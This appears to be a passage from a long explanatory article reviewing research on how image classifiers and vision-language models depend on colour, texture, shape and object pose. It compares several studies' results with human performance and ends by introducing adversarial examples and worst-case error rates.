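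Greyscale replaces the three numbers with a weighted average, 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The channel swap in the table moves the green numbers into the red channel, the blue into the green and the red into the blue. This rotates every hue by a third of the colour wheel.

A swap changes more than the object's hue. By the greyscale formula, the orange pixel has a brightness of 171 and the violet one only 77, so the fruit also gets much darker. Grass turns crimson or blue, which makes the context strange too. White, grey and black don't change, because their three numbers are equal.

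Recolouring only the object avoids the problem with the background, but the tester has to trace the object's outline accurately. Unlike the other methods, greyscale destroys information. A tester can undo a channel swap by moving the channels back but can't recover the original hues from a grey picture alone.

### Which classes depend on colour

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, converted ImageNet's test photographs to greyscale and ran them through GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on colour photographs. Its score fell by 60 percentage points for fruits, 43 for vegetables and 67 for prepared dishes. It fell by only 3 points for wheeled vehicles and didn't change for seats and electronic equipment.

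Some manufactured objects were exceptions. The score fell by 84 points for lifeboats, 58 for tennis balls and 42 for lipsticks, each of which had a particular colour in the training photographs. The drop evidently depended on how much an object's colour varied in training, regardless of whether the object was natural.

The researchers also looked for the units inside GoogLeNet that responded most to strawberries. The most important one detected red objects. Two others detected dots and bumps, and a fourth detected triangular natural objects. Neither grey nor unripe strawberries activated the red detector, so the network often misclassified both.

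Two years later, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested wrong colours instead of missing ones. They took the photographs that a classifier called VGG16 had labelled correctly, swapped the channels in two different ways and counted how often the correct label survived. These are some of the most and least affected classes, with two kinds of vehicle for comparison:

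| Class | Photographs | Kept the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a hound) | 31 | 0% |
| Potpie | 28 | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 1.4% |
| School bus | 42 | 8.3% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.3% |
| Streetcar | 41 | 97.6% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |
| Electric fan | 37 | 100% |

In 80 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the classifier no longer gave at least three quarters of the photographs their original label. To find the evidence behind an answer, the team also blanked out as much of a picture as possible while preserving the classifier's output. The parts left of the school buses were mostly yellow, while those left of the minivans were mostly edges, in no consistent colour.

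The perfect score for zebras is weak evidence that VGG16 can ignore colour, because a channel swap does not change black and white. The zebras looked normal, and only the ground was oddly coloured. Photocopiers, safes and the Weimaraner, a grey dog, kept their labels more than 96% of the time, probably for the same reason. Pickup trucks and tractors are better evidence that a classifier can ignore colour, because many are brightly painted and both kept their labels about 96% of the time.

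The result for redbones is also ambiguous. The redbone is named for its red coat, and ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, including a black-and-tan coonhound. If VGG16 labelled a violet redbone as another hound, it still recognised a dog. The published figures show only whether the label stayed the same, not how often VGG16 chose another dog breed.

Colour is part of what some labels mean. Alsallakh and colleagues give the example of green snakes, which are hard to tell from similar snakes without their colour. A dyed redbone is still a redbone by descent, but people looking at a photograph may have little besides colour to identify it by. For such classes, a tester can't assume that the correct label stays the same after recolouring.

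### Why a wrong colour can be worse than none

In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained classifiers on normal pictures from six collections and tested them on versions in normal, grey and wrong colours. They made the wrong colours by swapping colour channels. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on three of the collections.

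| Collection | Training | Normal | Grey | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 kinds of object) | From scratch | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds) | From scratch | 40.9% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| CUB (200 species of bird) | From scratch | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| CUB | After earlier training on ImageNet | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| CUB | The same, plus practice with shuffled channels | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% |

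Wrong colours did more damage than grey in every row except the last. The odds reasoning in the previous section explains how this can happen. Suppose the shape and peel of a fruit favour "orange" over "plum" by 20 to 1, and its orange colour multiplies that by 50 (these numbers are also invented). The combined odds are 1,000 to 1 for "orange". If grey carried no information about the fruit, the odds would be 20 to 1. But if violet favours "plum" by 100 to 1, the combined odds become 5 to 1 for "plum".

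Removing the colour from a photograph can mislead a classifier trained on colour photographs, because some objects really are grey. GoogLeNet confused grey food mainly with classes from groups such as tableware, cookware, fungus and fish. Nothing in its input showed whether the colour had been removed or the food was actually grey.

Singh and colleagues suggest a further reason, which is that a grey picture is closer than a colour-swapped one to the training images in its mix of colour-channel values. In their measurements, greyscale always shifted this mix less than a swap did. This fits the order of the results but doesn't explain the size of the drops. The shifts were the same for STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but greyscale lowered accuracy by 6 points on STL-10 and 21 on Tiny ImageNet. The researchers propose that the number of classes may matter, and telling 200 kinds of thing apart plausibly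 takes more clues than telling ten apart.

The last row shows that the order isn't fixed. The team trained this version of the network on pictures with randomly shuffled channels and other colour changes, then finished training it on normal pictures. Its accuracy on birds in wrong colours rose to 69.9%, well above its 45.4% on grey ones. The network probably learned what each species looks like under several channel orders, which is possible because a swap rearranges the colour information without destroying it. If it had learned to ignore colour instead, the two figures should be close. The training also lowered its accuracy on normal pictures by 6 points.

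Scores are much lower when researchers search for colours that cause mistakes. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran repeatedly shifted the hue and saturation of whole pictures at random until the classifier made a mistake. VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell to 5.7%. This is a worst-case figure, like the result of Xiao and colleagues' search through backgrounds.

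### People and wrong colours

Singh and colleagues modelled their comparison on experiments with people. In 1999, James Tanaka and Lynn Presnell had people name objects in their usual colours, in grey and in wrong colours. People were fastest with the usual colours, slower with grey and slowest with the wrong colours. Colour helped with objects that have a diagnostic colour, such as fruit, but made little difference for things like aeroplanes. Inês Bramão and colleagues later reviewed such experiments and also found that colour helps most when it is diagnostic.

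The order is the same as for the classifiers, but the size of the effect is hard to compare. Singh and colleagues note that the differences in accuracy were much larger for the networks than for people. However, a person can take a little longer over a blue strawberry and still get it right, so much of the effect on people appears as slower responses. ResNet-18 does the same amount of computation for every picture, so only its errors can reveal the effect. The drop from 61% to 6% on birds may also exaggerate the contrast, because few people could name 200 species of bird without relying on plumage.

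What people know about an object also affects the colour they see, which is called memory colour. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested for a similar effect in models, using computer-rendered objects such as mugs, sofas and teddy bears in 957 colours. The models' colour words depended on the object. Common colour words made up 55% of Qwen2.5's answers for plain patches of colour and 90% for objects. A model may call a crimson mug "red" because that is the everyday word, so a wrong colour name doesn't prove that memory colour affected its answer.

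### Asking a model for the colour

Golovanevsky and colleagues built a dataset called Visual CounterFact to create conflicts between what vision-language models have learned about objects and what a picture shows. They added objects from ImageNet and another collection to the 190 from the survey, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to supply typical colours. For each object, they found a photograph on a white background. They picked a colour that was unlikely for the object according to a vision-language model, and changed the hue inside the object's outline while preserving its texture and shading. This produced 575 pairs of images, such as a red strawberry and a blue one.

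Three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered two questions. The first, "What color is this strawberry?", is about the colour in the picture, and the second, "What color are most strawberries?", is about general knowledge. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | "This", original | "This", recoloured | "Most", original | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
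| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models identified altered colours almost as accurately as normal ones, with drops of 0.4 to 4.2 points. Most of their wrong answers to questions about "this" object were similar colours, such as "gold" for orange. But when the question was about strawberries in general, a blue one in the picture often led them to answer "blue", and accuracy fell by 40 to 46 points.

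With the altered Adidas logo, models did the opposite and gave the usual number of stripes. Colour may be easier to read because it covers the whole object, whereas an extra stripe is a small detail that a model has to find and count. Some of the errors may also come from the word "most", which a model could take to refer to the strawberries in the picture.

### How a model settles between sight and memory

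To see how an answer develops, Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the language model's final layer to its intermediate states, much as Bersch and colleagues did with image patches. When LLaVA-Next was asked about "most" strawberries, the probability of "red" tended to rise in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. The two answers changed places at least once on 58% of the recoloured pictures in LLaVA-Next, but on only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro, although the paper describes a general shift from memory to sight.

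They also found a way to steer the answer. For a given layer, let hᵢ(this) and hᵢ(most) be the internal vectors at the last position of the text when the model receives recoloured picture i with each question. The steering vector is the average difference over all D pictures:

v = (1/D) Σᵢ [hᵢ(this) − hᵢ(most)]

Adding v to the model's internal state shifts the answer towards the colour in the picture, and subtracting it shifts it towards the usual colour. The team did this over consecutive layers, choosing the range that worked best for each model.

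The headline result, a change in 92.5% of colour answers on average, applies only to steering towards the picture. Steering towards memory, which a user would need to correct the errors on "most" questions, worked for 57.2% of answers in LLaVA-Next, 56.8% in Qwen2-VL and 46.3% in Janus-Pro. The vectors are averages over the same dataset that supplied the test pictures, so they might work less well on other pictures.

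Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for this difference. They used 469 of the recoloured pictures and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families. Their general-knowledge question, "What color is a strawberry usually?", was clearer than the earlier one. The models gave the usual colour 17.7% to 55.7% of the time on recoloured pictures, against more than 90% on the originals, so the wording of the earlier question can't be the whole explanation.

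The researchers focused on attention heads, components that move information between positions in the input. They ran a model twice on the same image of a blue strawberry, asking once for the visible colour and once for the usual one. They then copied one head's output from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect in either direction, and most of these were in the second half of the network.

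Next, they switched off all the heads that had promoted the answer from the other run. This changed 68% to 96% of answers to the "usually" question, typically from "red" to "blue", but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the visible colour. The researchers conclude that these models answer from the image by default, and that answering from memory depends on a few heads overriding this. That would explain why the earlier steering worked better towards the picture than towards memory.

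The analysis covers only pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly. For the smallest Qwen model that is at most about 83 of the 469, so the heads account for its occasional correct answers from memory. Comparing two questions may also pick out heads that process the wording of the question, so Lietzow and colleagues checked this by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. Switching off the heads they found that way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of answers about the visible colour, which makes the default look less robust in some models.

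They also repeated the search on strange pictures from WHOOPS!, such as a snowplow clearing sand, where the competing answers are "snow" and "sand". The search found most of the same heads, so these heads aren't specific to colour. The size of the effect on these pictures is uncertain because only 17 to 33 were usable per model.

### Asking for the name instead

All these questions contain the object's name. A model that reads "What color is this strawberry?" doesn't have to recognise a strawberry, and it could answer the "usually" question without the picture. High scores on Visual CounterFact therefore don't show that vision-language models have overcome the problem VGG16 had with oranges.

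*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tests three vision-language models on greyscale images of 708 kinds of object, using the question "What object is shown in this image?" The models named the right category for 53.0%, 57.1% and 61.3% of them. Without scores for the same pictures in colour, these figures don't show how much losing colour affected accuracy, since some of the objects are specialised or scientific and would be hard to name anyway. When asked about the visible colour, all the models did poorly, even though the right answer was always grey.

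Another benchmark, *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), has separate tasks for naming the object and its colour in counterintuitive pictures. One proprietary model named the object correctly 42.86% of the time, and most models scored around 30% on colour, far below the 82% to 84% on Visual CounterFact. The pictures include objects in unlikely combinations, so a naming error may be due to context. *ColorBench* (2025), a broader test of colour perception, also includes object recognition questions, some of which most models get wrong.

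Visual CounterFact's pictures would suit a more direct test. A tester could show each model both versions of all 575 objects, ask "What is this?" and compare its scores on the two. The white background would remove most of the context, and people could name the same objects as a baseline.

### An orange, a minibus and two strawberries

VGG16 kept the correct label for a recoloured orange in only one of 70 trials. The two channel swaps turn an orange violet or bluish green. The violet version is the better test, provided the picture is sharp enough to show the peel. ImageNet's labels include the Granny Smith apple, which is a reasonable guess for a round green fruit in a small picture. Oranges can also stay green when ripe in hot climates, so a green one isn't necessarily unnatural.

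Painting a minibus school-bus yellow gives it another vehicle's diagnostic colour. VGG16's reliance on yellow suggests that it might call such a minibus a school bus, but the channel swaps don't test this, because losing a label when yellow is removed doesn't prove that yellow is enough to produce it. A tester could photograph a minibus and a school bus, make a yellow and a white version of each, and see whether the label depends on the colour or the type of vehicle.

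The correct answer is also less certain than for the orange. A school bus is a vehicle that takes children to school, and a yellow minibus may do that. In North America yellow is a standard signal of this use, while in Britain a school bus may be any colour. Lettering, warning lights and a folding stop sign would identify a school bus more reliably than paint, so the picture should show clearly whether the vehicle has them.

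White strawberries are real but rare, whereas blue ones are known mainly from edited pictures. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, use the white strawberry as an example of a rare fact when preparing training questions for vision-language models. They ask a model about an object's colour many times, with varied wording and no picture, and count how often it gives a particular answer. If that answer appears less than 80% of the time, they keep the fact unchanged. If it appears more often, as "red" does for strawberries, they substitute an uncommon colour. This measures how strongly the model associates the object with a colour, but not whether the object exists in that colour. A model might never answer "white" or "blue", in which case the method would treat the two alike.

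For a classifier like GoogLeNet, the white and blue strawberries both lack the red that activates its most important strawberry detector. The white one also resembles an unripe strawberry, which GoogLeNet often got wrong. But a larger training set may include labelled white strawberries, and it probably includes far fewer blue ones. If a model trained on such a set names the white strawberry but not the blue one, familiarity with the colour is a likely reason. Editing is another, because only the blue strawberry's photograph has been altered. To rule that out, the tester could edit a red strawberry to make it white and check that the model names it as reliably as a real white one.

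## Silhouettes, misleading textures and unusual poses

Recolouring an object or moving it somewhere odd doesn't change its shape, and people can often name an object from its shape alone, such as a cat from its shadow. A vision model that represents shape should also be able to recognise a cat in silhouette or a chair lying on its side.

"Form" can mean an object's whole outline, the layout of its parts, or small pieces of contour such as the tip of an ear. A model might recognise these pieces without registering how they fit together. Some experimenters test whether a model recognises form by separating an object's outline from its surface, for example by blacking out the inside or covering it with the texture of something else. Others rotate the intact object, which changes its outline in the picture.

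### A cat in elephant skin

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surface texture of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a classifier that ranks 1,000 labels. The label for the shape ranked first for only 5 of the 40 images, and 209th on average. A random order would put it at about 500th, so the outline had some influence. Shape mattered more than texture for manufactured and rigid objects, but texture mattered more for animals.

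The following year, Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this type, which used hundreds of pictures combining the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat's silhouette in cracked grey elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans, and an aeroplane full of overlapping clock faces. People named the shape almost every time, while four classifiers tended to go by the texture, with answers such as "elephant", "can" and "clock".

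A single number, the shape bias, summarises such results:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, which can make the result misleading. In a hypothetical example, three models each classify 100 of these pictures.

| | Named the shape | Named the texture | Named neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
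| Model A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Model B | 2 | 6 | 92 | 25% |
| Model C | 18 | 2 | 80 | 90% |

Model C has by far the highest shape bias, yet it identifies fewer shapes than model A. Shape bias measures how often a model chooses shape over texture when the two conflict. It can rise because the model gets better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the 2019 result on convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The paper, by a team at Trento and the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, argues that the earlier experiment had conceptual and methodological weaknesses. One difficulty is that conflicting cues force a choice. A picture of a cat in elephant skin contains evidence for both animals, and a model may register the cat's outline well but give the skin more weight.

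The team therefore removed cues instead of setting them against each other. Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them breaks up outlines, smoothing removes fine texture, and greyscale removes colour. The drop in accuracy after each change indicates how much a model needed the missing cue. Models for everyday photographs depended most on shape, although standard convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning pieces of contour. Models for medical images depended most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more heavily on texture. These differences would make sense if networks learn whatever is informative in their training pictures, since a forest seen from above, for example, has no typical outline.

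It is hard to remove one cue without changing others. Scrambling adds edges that weren't in the photograph, and strong smoothing blurs outlines along with textures. A cue can also seem more important than another just because the tester removed more of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these networks use shape than of how much they use it compared with texture.

### Whole shapes and pieces of contour

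Before this dispute, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs could account for people's shape judgements on several sets of images where most earlier models had failed. The networks were sensitive to tiny changes in shape. They also responded to what psychologists call non-accidental properties, which tend to stay the same when the viewpoint changes, such as whether an edge is straight or curved.

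A network can do this without representing the whole shape. The early layers of a convolutional network respond to small patches, and many designs have a late step that averages over all positions, so an ear, a whisker and a paw can each add to the score for "cat" wherever they are. The later layers cover larger areas and could register how the parts fit together, but training does little to make them do so if the parts alone are enough to get the label right.

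Baker and colleagues tested for this by rearranging silhouettes so that the overall shape was lost but the pieces of contour remained. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks kept giving the same labels. When the researchers altered the fine detail of the contours but kept the overall shape, the networks failed and people did not. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, similarly disrupted the layout of animal silhouettes, which again lowered people's performance but not the networks'. A higher score on rearranged silhouettes is a worse sign, because a network that still answers "cat" when the cat's parts are in the wrong places can't have used their arrangement.

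*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests the use of arrangement directly, with pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. The pieces form one kind of object in the first picture and a different kind in the second. The local texture is the same in both, so a model can name both objects only if it responds to how the pieces fit together. Scores varied widely across the 86 models, and the best came from vision transformers trained on pictures paired with text or on unlabelled pictures. The paper also argues that a good vision system would combine shape and texture, so the two should not be treated as rivals.

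Researchers disagree about whether better training could give convolutional networks the same ability. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that it can't if the networks are purely feed-forward, meaning that information travels only from input to output. Kayyam attributes these networks' preference for texture to their architecture, and argues that only designs that integrate information across the whole image will remove it, not more data or altered training pictures.

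Experiments show that training can change how a network uses shape, even when the architecture stays the same. Ordinary feed-forward convolutional networks don't join aligned bits of edge into a continuous contour as people do, but researchers have fine-tuned them to do it. Others have imitated the development of a child's eyesight by training networks on pictures that begin blurred and pale and gradually sharpen. These networks had a higher shape bias than earlier methods had reached. Neither result shows that such a network handles shape as well as a person does.

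### Animals made of crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in the journal *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 networks. Biyu He leads the group at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine. A report by the news agency dpa-AFX, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"), describes how the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others were filled with rows of many small objects, which preserved the objects' inner detail but destroyed the typical outline.

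None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all these conditions. They consistently scored below people when shown only silhouettes. Networks trained on pictures with accompanying text had much more humanlike accuracy overall than those trained on pictures alone, but they lost this advantage when an object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with many small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the models failed. They labelled cats and butterflies as crosswords, window grilles or chain mail, as Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) also reports. The news agency's report, also carried by the Swiss site cash.ch, adds "nematode", a kind of worm.

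These answers are more reasonable than they sound. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode", so many of the models were probably choosing from that list, and a patch of small crosses does look like chain mail. A person follows a convention about pictures in taking the cat to be the subject and the crosses to be its filling, but there is no way to tell a classifier about that convention. The experiment is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the one with the cat in elephant skin.

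The black silhouettes are better evidence because plain black doesn't suggest any other object. But they differ from training photographs in many ways, whereas people see silhouettes on road signs and in picture books. The agency's report ranks the results but gives no percentages, so readers can't tell whether the best models were slightly or far behind people on silhouettes. The size of the gap matters because it varied between models in the anagram test.

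### Turning the object

The tests described so far keep the object's outline from the original photograph. But a solid object's outline changes with the viewing direction, and a model that represents the object's form should recognise it from most directions. Rotating an object in the plane of the picture, such as by turning a photograph of a chair on its side, moves its parts without hiding any of them. Rotating it out of that plane, such as by tipping the chair towards the camera, can hide the legs behind the seat and make the back look like a thin strip.

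In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects in many orientations. Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, two standard classifiers of the time, mislabelled most of the poses. However, rendering can show a bus at any angle, including many that a driver would never see.

For ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu and colleagues released the same year, paid workers photographed real household objects with a mobile app, varying each object's rotation, the viewpoint and the background. The set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes, and its licence forbids using the pictures for training. Leading classifiers scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

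In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) questioned how much of this drop comes from pose. ImageNet photographs typically show one object in close-up, while those in ObjectNet often contain several, and a classifier that names the wrong one gets no credit. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in 18,574 pictures and gave six networks only the contents of each box. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on the full pictures. Scores in those tests were lower than the original ones, possibly because the pictures were processed differently.

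Bananas are an extreme case, as the networks recognised 26.88% of them in the full pictures and 70.3% in the boxes. Cropping doesn't change a banana's pose, so the difference must come from its size in the frame and its surroundings. Borji concluded that networks still did far worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but also that many ObjectNet pictures are hard for people. Pose can't explain all of the remaining gap, because a box still contains some background and some objects are partly hidden.

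The scores from 2019 are also out of date. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP named 72.3% of the objects correctly, compared with 32.6% for an ImageNet-trained classifier that matched CLIP on ImageNet.

### Which angles cause trouble

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, again used computer rendering to isolate pose. They used models of 17 objects, including a tank, a tractor, and barber, folding and rocking chairs. They rotated each object about one axis at a time and placed it on two backgrounds that suited it and on plain grey. The set, ObjectPose, has 27,540 images. The control images show the same objects within 10 degrees of upright.

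All 38 networks did worse on the turned objects, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaging 29.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on about 300 million pictures, had the smallest drop. Networks trained on very large datasets generally did much better, but dataset size wasn't the only factor. A smaller network trained by the same method on the same pictures did no better than many trained on less data, and the SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion pictures, didn't beat Noisy Student. Noisy Student's training also included artificially rotated and slanted pictures, while SWAG's did not.

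Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by 90 degrees. One likely reason is that an object seen from behind or upside down often has roughly the same outline, only flipped, while a long object turned by 90 degrees may point straight at the camera. Rotations in the plane of the picture hide no part of the object, but they reduced accuracy nearly as much as the other rotations for most networks, which suggests that hidden parts are not the main problem.

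The best network made some reasonable mistakes. It confused a hammerhead shark with other sharks when the head was out of sight, as a person would. But it also labelled a cannon as a harp or a guillotine, a chair as a plough and a tank as a shield.

Abbas and Deny then combined several changes. Turning the objects about all three axes cost the networks another 6 to 16.5 points, and changing the object's size as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted the combined accuracy of most networks:

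P(right when turned and resized) = P(right when turned) × P(right when resized)

A network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of resized ones should therefore be right on 56% of objects with both changes. This is the product of the two rates, as one would expect if the two changes caused errors independently. The loss is smaller than in the invented example of the goat in the tree.

The effect was much smaller with real objects. On videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects, the networks' average accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the videos as on the photographs. People walking around a chair see its back and sides but rarely its underside, so networks may handle most everyday views well and still fail on rare ones.

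### People with limited time

In their earlier study, Abbas and Deny judged by eye which errors a person would avoid. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues tested people on the same pictures as the models. They chose 51 kinds of object, rendered each in 180 random orientations without a background, and ran the pictures through EfficientNet, the best performer in the earlier study. The final set had 147 images: 51 of upright objects, 51 of turned objects that EfficientNet recognised, and 45 of turned objects that it got wrong.

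The test offered two names for each picture, one correct and one wrong. The wrong name was EfficientNet's mistake or, where EfficientNet had been right, a high-ranking alternative. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another 12 saw it for 150. A flickering checkerboard followed for half a second, to interrupt the processing of the image, before the two names appeared. Afterwards people saw the same pictures again, together with the names and without a time limit, and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

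| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
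| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Random answers would score 50%, so the low scores look better than they are. If people guess whenever they fail to recognise an object, 69.8% correct means they recognised only about 40% of the turned objects, compared with 98% when they had unlimited time. The same calculation gives 34% for the five classifiers. This estimate is less exact, because the wrong names were ones a similar network had rated as plausible.

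Nearly half of the turned objects were chosen because EfficientNet had failed on them, which also put the networks at a disadvantage. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the turned objects that EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on the others. The selection explains only part of the gap between people and networks, because even on the easier group SWAG reached only 82%, while people with unlimited time were right nearly 100% of the time.

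Ollikka and colleagues report that neither architecture nor training set size affected the classifiers' performance. The five networks they picked were all trained on large datasets and were among the most robust in the earlier study, so there was little variation left to find. Their result therefore need not contradict that study's finding about very large datasets.

Among the vision-language models, the two Gemini models named turned objects almost as well as people with unlimited time, while Claude 3 Opus scored below chance. Claude's low score may be partly because the scoring counted any answer other than the two names as wrong. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and their makers have since replaced them, so their scores don't show how current models do.

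### Similar scores, different mistakes

People with 40 milliseconds and the five classifiers had almost the same accuracy on turned objects. If the classifiers resemble a person's first glance, as some neuroscientists have proposed, the two should also fail on the same pictures. Ollikka and colleagues checked this with a measure called error consistency. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time will often agree by chance. They'll both be right on 49% of the pictures and both wrong on 9%, which makes 58% in total. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is:

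c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency then compares this with the agreement that the researchers observe:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 when the observers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. If the two observers in the example agreed on 79% of the pictures, κ would be (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5.

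The networks were significantly more consistent with each other than with people. Part of this difference may come from noise in the human data, because an observer whose errors are partly random can't be highly consistent with anyone. Each person saw an object in only one pose, so the researchers had to combine three people's answers to cover every turned picture. People's errors were also less predictable than the networks'.

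But the results for individual pictures suggest a real difference. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People struggled to tell a jellyfish from a lampshade of similar shape and colour, but the networks recognised the jellyfish, perhaps from the fine pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details, even when people have only 40 milliseconds to look.

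This fits the silhouette experiments, but it's an interpretation of selected examples. The researchers point out that a proper test would change the texture of three-dimensional objects independently of their structure. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) provides 120,000 images of this type, showing objects with substituted textures from many viewpoints. It also addresses a limitation of silhouettes, which show only the outer contour and omit the shape information in shading and inner contours.

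### What the extra time may do

In 1985, Pierre Jolicoeur found that people took longer to name a sketch of an everyday object the further it was rotated from upright. Accuracy at short exposures gives some information about when the extra processing for rotated objects happens. The brain keeps processing a picture after it disappears, but the checkerboard shown next probably disrupts that processing.

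Ollikka and colleagues consider three compatible explanations. The simplest is that evidence accumulates during a longer look. Coarse and fine details reach the brain's visual areas at different times and the signals are noisy, so a longer look allows more signals to arrive and the noise to average out.

Another is feedback within the visual system. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, information mostly travels forward from one visual area to the next, much as it does through the layers of a classifier. Later areas then begin sending signals back to earlier ones, which may help to group features and fill in hidden parts. A mask that arrives after 40 milliseconds could interrupt this feedback before it has much effect, while one after 150 milliseconds would leave it some time to work. Accuracy on turned objects was almost 19 points higher at the longer exposure.

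The third explanation is slower communication between the visual system and other parts of the brain, including those that direct attention and move the eyes from one part of an object to another. These exchanges seem to start only after about 150 milliseconds, so they can't explain that first improvement. They might explain some of the further rise from 88.4% to 98.9% when people had unlimited time. But those people could also read the two names while looking at the picture, and they had already seen it once. Someone who knows that the choice is between "stretcher" and "matchstick" can check the picture for wheels or a mattress. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages from the effect of time.

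None of the five classifiers can do anything comparable, because each scores its labels in a single pass, without being given the two names to choose between. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that adding feedback connections to such networks might make them more robust to unusual poses. Vision-language models receive the two names with the picture, which may be one reason most of them did better than the classifiers. Their training data may be another.

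Gemini's scores make it doubtful that an artificial system needs the extra time that helped people recognise objects in unusual poses. Gemini 1.5 Flash named 97.7% of the turned objects correctly, although the instructions asked for an answer of one or two words, which left little room for working through the problem in text. Different training may allow a model to do without the extra time.

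## Inputs built or chosen to make a model fail

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a model err, often through a change that people can't see. A photograph of a goat in a tree is unusual but not adversarial, because nobody staged it to fool a model. To make an adversarial example, researchers search for an alteration that works against a particular network. They also collect ordinary photographs that a model has already got wrong. In both cases, the model's errors determine which pictures go into the test, and this affects what the scores mean.

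### Average cases and worst cases

Suppose a tester can paste each object onto any of 50 backgrounds, and a model misnames the object in 2% of the combinations, with the errors scattered at random. Its average-case error rate is 2%. Its worst-case error rate, which counts an object as a failure if any of the 50 backgrounds causes an error, is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The searches for misleading backgrounds and harmful colour shifts in earlier sections produced worst-case rates.

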